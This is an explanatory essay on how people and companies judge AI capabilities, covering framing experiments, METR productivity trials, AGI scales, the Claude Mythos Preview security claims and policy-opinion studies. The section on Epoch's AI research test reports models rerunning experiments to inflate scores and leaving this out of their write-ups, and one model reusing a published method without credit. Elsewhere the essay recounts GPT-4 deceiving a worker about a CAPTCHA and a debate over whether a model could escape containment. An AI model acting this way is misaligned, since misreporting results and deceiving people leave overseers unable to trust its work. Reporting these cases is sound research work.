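An experiment with a stronger message got a different result. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed 470 Americans either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who watched the companion video were more likely to believe that the models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory, and a follow-up with 604 people found the same. The two results are compatible, because Hou and colleagues changed the wording but not the content, while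 the companion video made a different claim about what a language model is. People can also believe that a chatbot has intentions without believing that it can do a teacher's job.

How a product behaves can also matter. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, and the instructions described it in the active voice. For the other half, it was a "black box" with no human features.

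At the end, 34% of the first group gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% of the second. Giving the AI all of a set of ten easy and ten hard problems would produce about 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best plan. The experiment had only 117 participants, and it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the name and the typing.

Direct claims about how good a model is seem to have the most lasting influence. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 US workers one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each worker first read a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those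 who had read an unflattering one.

Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The gap between the groups' ratings narrowed but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on the real model, not the description, and had no clear relation to how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it did predict that change. Regular users have much more experience than three short tasks provide, so the descriptions might matter less after a few months of use.

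### A wrong picture of how AI works

A person's idea of how a chatbot works also affects what they expect of it. Many people in the Searchlight survey pictured a chatbot as a database, which can lead the same person to both overestimate and underestimate AI. Suppose a man with this picture is in a dispute over a garden fence and asks a chatbot for earlier court rulings. A database with no matching entry returns nothing, so when the chatbot names a ruling, he assumes the ruling exists. But a model working without a search tool may have made it up. Later he needs a letter that answers each of his neighbour's complaints. The chatbot is better at this task and would probably do it well, but he doesn't ask because he thinks no database could contain that letter.

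Even people who gave the survey's intended answer, that a chatbot guesses which words come next, could underestimate AI. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against treating that answer as the whole story. Companies first train a model to predict the next piece of text, but they then train it further on examples and human preferences, and build it into products that can search the web, run programs and check the results. Someone who knows only about the first stage might conclude that a chatbot can't be trusted with a long multiplication, even though the product can run a calculator.

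Mistaken beliefs about memory also lead people to overestimate or underestimate what a chatbot can do. A conversation doesn't change the underlying model, so a correction lasts only as long as the conversation unless the product saves it separately. A shop owner who corrects a chatbot's mistake about the shop's refund policy may wrongly assume that it will now give every customer the right answer. The opposite belief, that a chatbot never remembers anything, is wrong for products that save information from conversations.

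Lin also criticises the argument over whether models think like people or understand nothing. People who hold the first view may take a fluent answer as a sign that the model has beliefs and would know when it is unsure. Those who hold the second may dismiss a correct proof as mimicry that gives no evidence of what the model can do next. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably. This is better advice than either view, but it requires testing that few users will do. Lin argues from examples rather than an experiment, and the Searchlight survey didn't test whether misunderstanding AI changes what people ask chatbots to do.

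### Experienced users and experts

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that even professional programmers with good tools misjudge AI, which suggests that people don't misjudge it mainly because they have used weak versions or tried it on the wrong kind of task. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the projects in the study, most of them large and mature. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

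| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. They believed this even though they had reported the time for each task themselves. The 95% range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts their belief that AI had saved them time. One likely explanation is that no developer did the same task both ways, so they could see how long a task took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

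The slowdown doesn't show that AI was useless to programmers in 2025. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting. Earlier experiments on simpler, artificial programming tasks found that AI saved time.

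By 2026 the slowdown had probably disappeared. In February, METR reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed people and tasks that AI helps most, or at least those that developers believe it helps most. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off.

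So the slowdown is out of date, but the evidence that people can't reliably judge how much AI helps them is still useful. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people with no special training also overestimate the benefits of AI on much simpler tasks, and use it more than they expect to. Almost nobody in the study said they would use AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% did.

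METR's newer survey shows how hard it is to measure AI's benefit by asking people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be true if people use AI to speed through tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate chart that adds little value. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

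The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them, and is confident that both exaggerated.

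METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favors the first explanation. It recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers, as well as employees, about the value of employees' work. Managers can see finished work, but people further from the job don't always make better estimates. In the 2025 trial, the outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers' own.

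## How have companies and researchers described AI's capabilities since 2022?

Few people can run an experiment like METR's, so most rely on what AI companies and researchers tell them about new models. METR's time horizons offer a rough check on whether those descriptions overstated or understated what the models could do. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives METR's 50% horizon for a leading model in each year. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR made the measurements.

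| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 (by May) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew more than a thousandfold in about four years, so a description of AI that was fair when written could be badly out of date two years later. The figures cover well-defined technical tasks, so they are a better guide to AI's skill at that kind of work than to how general it is.

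### Parrots and sparks, 2021 to 2023

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published before ChatGPT's release, contains the best-known description of a language model. It describes a system that strings together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

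Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the costs and harms of large language models, not their capabilities. It recommends that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs of larger models first, document their training data instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and look for research directions beyond ever larger models. Later progress in capabilities doesn't refute this advice, which rests mainly on those costs and harms.

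"Stochastic parrot" is a claim about how a model works, but many readers took it as a limit on what a model could do. The two were easy to confuse in 2021, because the writing of GPT-3, then the best-known model, often became incoherent within a page. The phrase was a poor forecast of capability. A system that could only rearrange what it had read would be very unlikely to prove theorems that nobody had proved before, and by 2026 models were doing this regularly.

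OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, posted on 24 February 2023, barely describes existing models. It defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" but doesn't list tasks or give a date. OpenAI promised to release more powerful systems gradually so that society could adjust, to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and to submit to independent audits before new releases. It also wrote that it would act as if the risks were existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Readers could infer that ChatGPT was a step towards AGI, but they couldn't tell from the post how big a step it was.

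Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's post to an imagined ExxonMobil statement on climate change, a fine one that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is about whether to trust OpenAI's promises, not whether OpenAI was right that AGI was coming.

A month later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which said that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Their main evidence was the range of tasks it could do. They gave it problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and asked for things its training data was unlikely to contain, such as a proof in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, or a unicorn drawn in a programming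 language for technical diagrams. A model that only repeated its training data should have failed at these. Bubeck and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 planned badly, made mistakes in simple arithmetic and invented facts.

Outsiders had good reasons to doubt "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the Microsoft researchers called their own approach informal, and nobody else could repeat their tests because OpenAI never released that version of the model. The researchers were right that a single model could now do a very wide range of things, but "AGI" was far too strong a term for a system that succeeded about half the time on technical tasks that take people about four minutes. The paper was only a few weeks old when Morning Consult asked Americans about AGI in April 2023.

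### Attempts to grade generality, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale to replace the question "is it AGI?" Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* rates a system on performance, the depth of its capabilities compared with people's, and generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

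The scale has five levels above "no AI". An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and a system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to count as general at that level. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow virtuoso. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple programs but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so they classed them as "emerging AGI".

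"Levels of AGI" also judges AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Someone who thinks language models are parrots could therefore agree on a model's level with someone who thinks they understand.

The breadth axis is much cruder than the depth axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the scale but propose five levels of generality for AI agents. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they objected that *Levels of AGI* classifies systems only as "narrow" or "general". A system that can do a little over half of all cognitive tasks gets the same label as one that can do nearly all of them. Because the standard is "most tasks", a model that outperforms 90% of professionals on six tasks in ten and is useless at the other four could count as expert AGI.

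Companies usually compared their models with people instead of using scales like this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic. Users soon posted answers in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and maps it had made of the United States with invented state names. Altman said GPT-5 had seemed much dumber on the first day because of a fault in the software that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. In September Demis Hassabis, who heads the competing lab Google DeepMind, called talk of PhD-level intelligence nonsense. He argued, fairly, that a system really at that level across the board wouldn't make simple mistakes in school mathematics.

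The claim of "PhD-level" skill had some support, since GPT-5 answered most of the questions on a test that doctoral-level scientists had written. But the label overstated GPT-5's reliability and range. A person with a doctorate can also count the letters in a word, and anyone who took the comparison at face value would have wrongly expected the same of GPT-5.

Altman conceded at the same launch that GPT-5 wasn't AGI, partly because it doesn't keep learning after release. Two months later, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) quantified that weakness. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. It uses human tests adapted for AI to score ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total, so a system that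 matches the educated adult on all of them scores 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

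Ten of the thirty points that separate the two models come from sight and hearing. The score therefore measures the range of a model's abilities well, but it's easy to misread as a measure of how clever the model is. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics because the standard is an educated adult, so the proofs of 2026 could not have raised its score. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, so a system that could never store a new memory could still score 90%, although most employers would consider a person with that limitation unable to do the job.

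*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this definition highly for its tested method and clear comparison group, but criticises it for not settling whether a system has an ability that it shows only when prompted. The paper also finds that the models of 2025 fail the educated-adult standard, which requires them to match an educated adult's whole profile of abilities. This finding matters for the claim in *Nature* that AGI already exists, because that claim rests largely on how many subjects chatbots cover, and breadth of knowledge is the part of the profile where models do best.

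DeepMind returned to the problem in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which concludes that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance, and proposes a new list of abilities to test. After two and a half years of work, researchers still had no agreed scale. But *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI* both described the models of their time more accurately than the slogans did, and rated those models well below a competent, educated adult.

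### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 companies described their models less by comparing them to students and professors and more by citing things the models had done, such as finishing a task many hours long or proving a famous conjecture. They also began to announce models that most people couldn't use. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model, which it had not designed specially for security work, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used it over a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering.

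Anthropic gave three examples of flaws, all of which the developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

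Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the details. When Anthropic later reveals those details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that it had them in April.

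Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* stresses that the hacking danger posed by Anthropic's Mythos model came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. Other companies were making similar improvements, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already preparing a restricted release of its own.

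In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic suggested. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know what role people had played. But Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint and pointed out that a system needn't be AGI to do harm.

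The UK government's AI Security Institute did get to test the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a system to find hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

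### What Epoch AI found

Anthropic had described a leap in both discovery, which is finding a weakness in a program, and exploitation, which is working out how to use that weakness to crash the program or take it over. In June, Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged the two skills separately.

Anthropic was right about exploitation. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch's explanation is that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

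The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws was much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing gave its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The security company AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, data-transfer software that developers had already checked heavily with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than those tools.

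Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its main practical advantages are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. It rejected the view that the claims were just hype. The curl result is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it seems, since a model can't find flaws that aren't there. But it shows that, on the evidence available in June, "a leap" was too strong a description of the model's improvement at finding flaws.

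By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October it opened its most capable models, including a newer Mythos, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. The restriction proved temporary, as Anthropic had said in April it hoped it would.

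Some of the exaggeration came from people who retold the story. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published an explanatory video within days of the announcement. *Against Credulous AI Hype* objected to the video's argument that we couldn't contain such a model because the software confining it would have flaws that only the model could find. It argued that better tools for finding flaws should make people better at containing AI, which is closer to what Anthropic had argued. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that they had been overstated at about 50/50.

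News coverage of AI often starts from a company's announcement. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements. The study predates chatbots and covers one country, so it can't show whether reporters exaggerated Mythos, but it suggests why a company's inflated claim could reach the public before anyone had tested it.

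### Can AI do AI research?

AI companies also say that they are building automated AI researchers. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested how close they were to this goal by asking models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

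Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the part that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless reported gains, which they got by rerunning nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The AI models had themselves exaggerated what AI can do, and the researchers had to check every result by hand.

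Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failures. Knowing the method wasn't enough, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck. But the test covered only one technique, and the models might have done better on a different problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two other case studies.

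A month later METR published an estimate that seems to contradict all this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Epoch's test measured what AI can do alone, while METR's estimate was for a company full of people who use it. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace, the work goes faster by a factor of

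1 / (1 − s)

When s is one half, the factor is two. An AI that does the programming while people supply the ideas could therefore double the speed of research without being able to finish a project by itself. The formula is too simple, because research also depends on computing power, but it shows that both findings can be right. In late 2026 it was still an exaggeration to call a model an "automated AI researcher", but it was accurate to say that AI was speeding up AI research.

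Epoch's test of AI on its own office work supports the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Besides ease of grading, they give two reasons why benchmark scores look so much better: designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than from people, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

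### The Fields medallists' statement

In June 2026, mathematicians told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" about AI in a statement called the Leiden Declaration. They said the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, according to The Next Web.

On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, raised a different worry in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a famous problem mainly because solving it used to require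 new ideas, which other people would then spend years simplifying and teaching. A rushed proof without a proper explanation or credit to earlier work settles whether a statement is true but may not teach anyone anything.

By 18 September the declaration had over 7,000 signatures. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, publicly explained why he hadn't signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. He says they already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, so a community could learn to interpret an AI's proofs too.

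The declaration is unusually good evidence of AI's mathematical ability, because its signatories were criticising the companies and had no reason to flatter their products. Neither side in this argument doubts that ability. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, endorsed the June text and signed the September one. The two texts are compatible, because a company can oversell a product that is very good. But anyone who took "don't believe the hype" to mean that AI couldn't do serious mathematics was wrong within three months, as the models had improved faster than descriptions of them.

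### Marketing or disclosure?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why AI companies struggle to convince the public. Many people doubt, based on their own experience, that today's AI will transform their lives, and when a company warns that future AI could be dangerous, they become suspicious and ask why the company is racing to build it.

Critics who see the warnings as marketing can point to GPT-4's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in 2023. The card describes how GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test designed to keep bots off websites. It omits the experimenters' prompts and interventions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The article adds that companies publish these cards voluntarily, and suggests that a frightening story is better advertising than any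 a company could buy.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, similarly calls the warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

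The best argument that companies' warnings are disclosure rather than marketing is that those about Mythos Preview mostly held up when outsiders checked them. Anthropic let a government institute test the model and published hashes that would expose it if it had invented the flaws. It also gave up ordinary sales of its strongest model for a while, which makes advertising a less likely motive. Alarm can hurt the companies too. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman asked people to tone down the debate, though Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks who had inflamed it.

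Sceptics can cite GPT-2, an early language model, as a reader did under Marcus's post about Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it to write convincing fake text. It released the model that November, and no disaster followed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI was guessing how people might use GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that developers then had to fix.

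Marcus thinks that we can't separate real concern from fear used as marketing. He is probably right about motives, since a warning can be both sincere and good for business. But a company's motives don't determine whether its warning is true, which outsiders can often check. The claims that held up best were about specific abilities that others could test, such as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits. The label "PhD-level" held up badly because it didn't specify an ability. OpenAI's 2023 warning that a superintelligent AI could do grievous harm may be sincere, but no test of today's models can confirm it, so readers have more reason to consider who benefits.

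Companies sometimes understate AI's capabilities. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Investors can sue over a misleading S-1, which discourages exaggeration but also encourages cautious wording such as "may". Readers who discounted the filing as sales talk would have been further from METR's estimate than Anthropic was.

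## Does believing that AI is more capable change what people want from government?

Companies' claims about AI affect politics only if the people who believe them go on to want different laws. An ordinary poll can't show whether believing that powerful AI is close makes voters press their government to prepare for it, because people who rate AI highly also differ from other people in age, education and much else. Researchers can test this with an experiment that assigns messages at random, so any large difference in the answers afterwards must come from the message.

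### Telling people when AI will arrive

*Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested this assumption in March 2024 by randomly dividing 2,440 US adults into four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Each of these groups was given a different date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

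People who read "2026" supported job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every adult) about as much as people who read "2060". People given any date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies. When the dates were analyzed separately, only 2060 clearly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because it was easier to believe. UC Merced says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result and with the paper's abstract.

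It would be a mistake to conclude that beliefs about AI have no effect on policy views, because the message hardly changed the beliefs. The effect of a belief is roughly

effect of the belief = change in policy support / change in the belief

If the message convinced an extra 5% of readers that AI would soon take their job, and half of them came to support a basic income, belief would have a very strong effect on policy views, but total support would rise by only 2.5 points. The experiment would probably have missed that rise, because with about 610 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of four or five points between them. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and their data support that better than they support the claim that beliefs don't matter. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to change policy by publicising a predicted date.

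The same message might change beliefs more today, because a forecast that AI will replace nurses and programmers within two years is harder to dismiss than it was in March 2024. At that time, the best models could finish technical tasks that take people a few minutes, and models now finish programming tasks that take people a working week.

But fewer people are left to win over, at least on regulation in general. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025 (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eight in ten want the government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Support for some proposals has almost no room to rise. In a June poll of likely voters by the AI Policy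 Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

A longer and more personal message can move beliefs further than a short text. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at a Harvard event in March 2026 that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the hour-long talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93%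 to 96%.

Beliefs changed a lot and priorities only a little, but agreement on priorities had little room to rise. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The belief that changed was also about how dangerous AI is, which depends on more than how capable it is.

### Arguments about jobs

Policy views moved more when the message included an argument for a policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They first asked how language models work, and only 24% correctly chose prediction. The rest chose a predefined set of rules or a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Random guessing would give 33%, and a right answer could earn 50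 cents, so most of the wrong answers were probably real misconceptions. Respondents still had firm expectations about the effects of AI, and 66% thought it would reduce the number of jobs.

Battiston and colleagues then showed most respondents one of three statements by a fictional politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Afterwards, all respondents said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each of which matched one of the statements.

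| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The statements shifted demand for government intervention in the expected direction, and the pessimistic one persuaded some readers that politicians should act. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, and about 3% did.

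All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts. Reading any political statement about AI may have made AI seem like the government's business. This explanation is likelier than people choosing policies based on their beliefs about AI's effects, because the optimistic and pessimistic statements should then have moved support in opposite directions. The exception was taxing robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favoured more than readers of the optimistic one did.

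Battiston and colleagues describe their results as similar in the three countries, but the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and only 2.7 in Germany, where the change could be due to chance. The effects were roughly twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about what they had just read. Reading carefully may strengthen the response, or careful readers may differ from others in ways that do. When the team questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, no effect on policy views remained. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which probably contributed.

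These effects aren't evidence about capability beliefs in particular, because the optimistic and pessimistic politicians could agree about what AI can do and disagree only about what employers will do with it. Each politician also told readers which policy to support.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig came closer to isolating the effect of beliefs about capability in *What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 manuscript. They showed workers a video of a language model doing the core task that people in their occupation do most often. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

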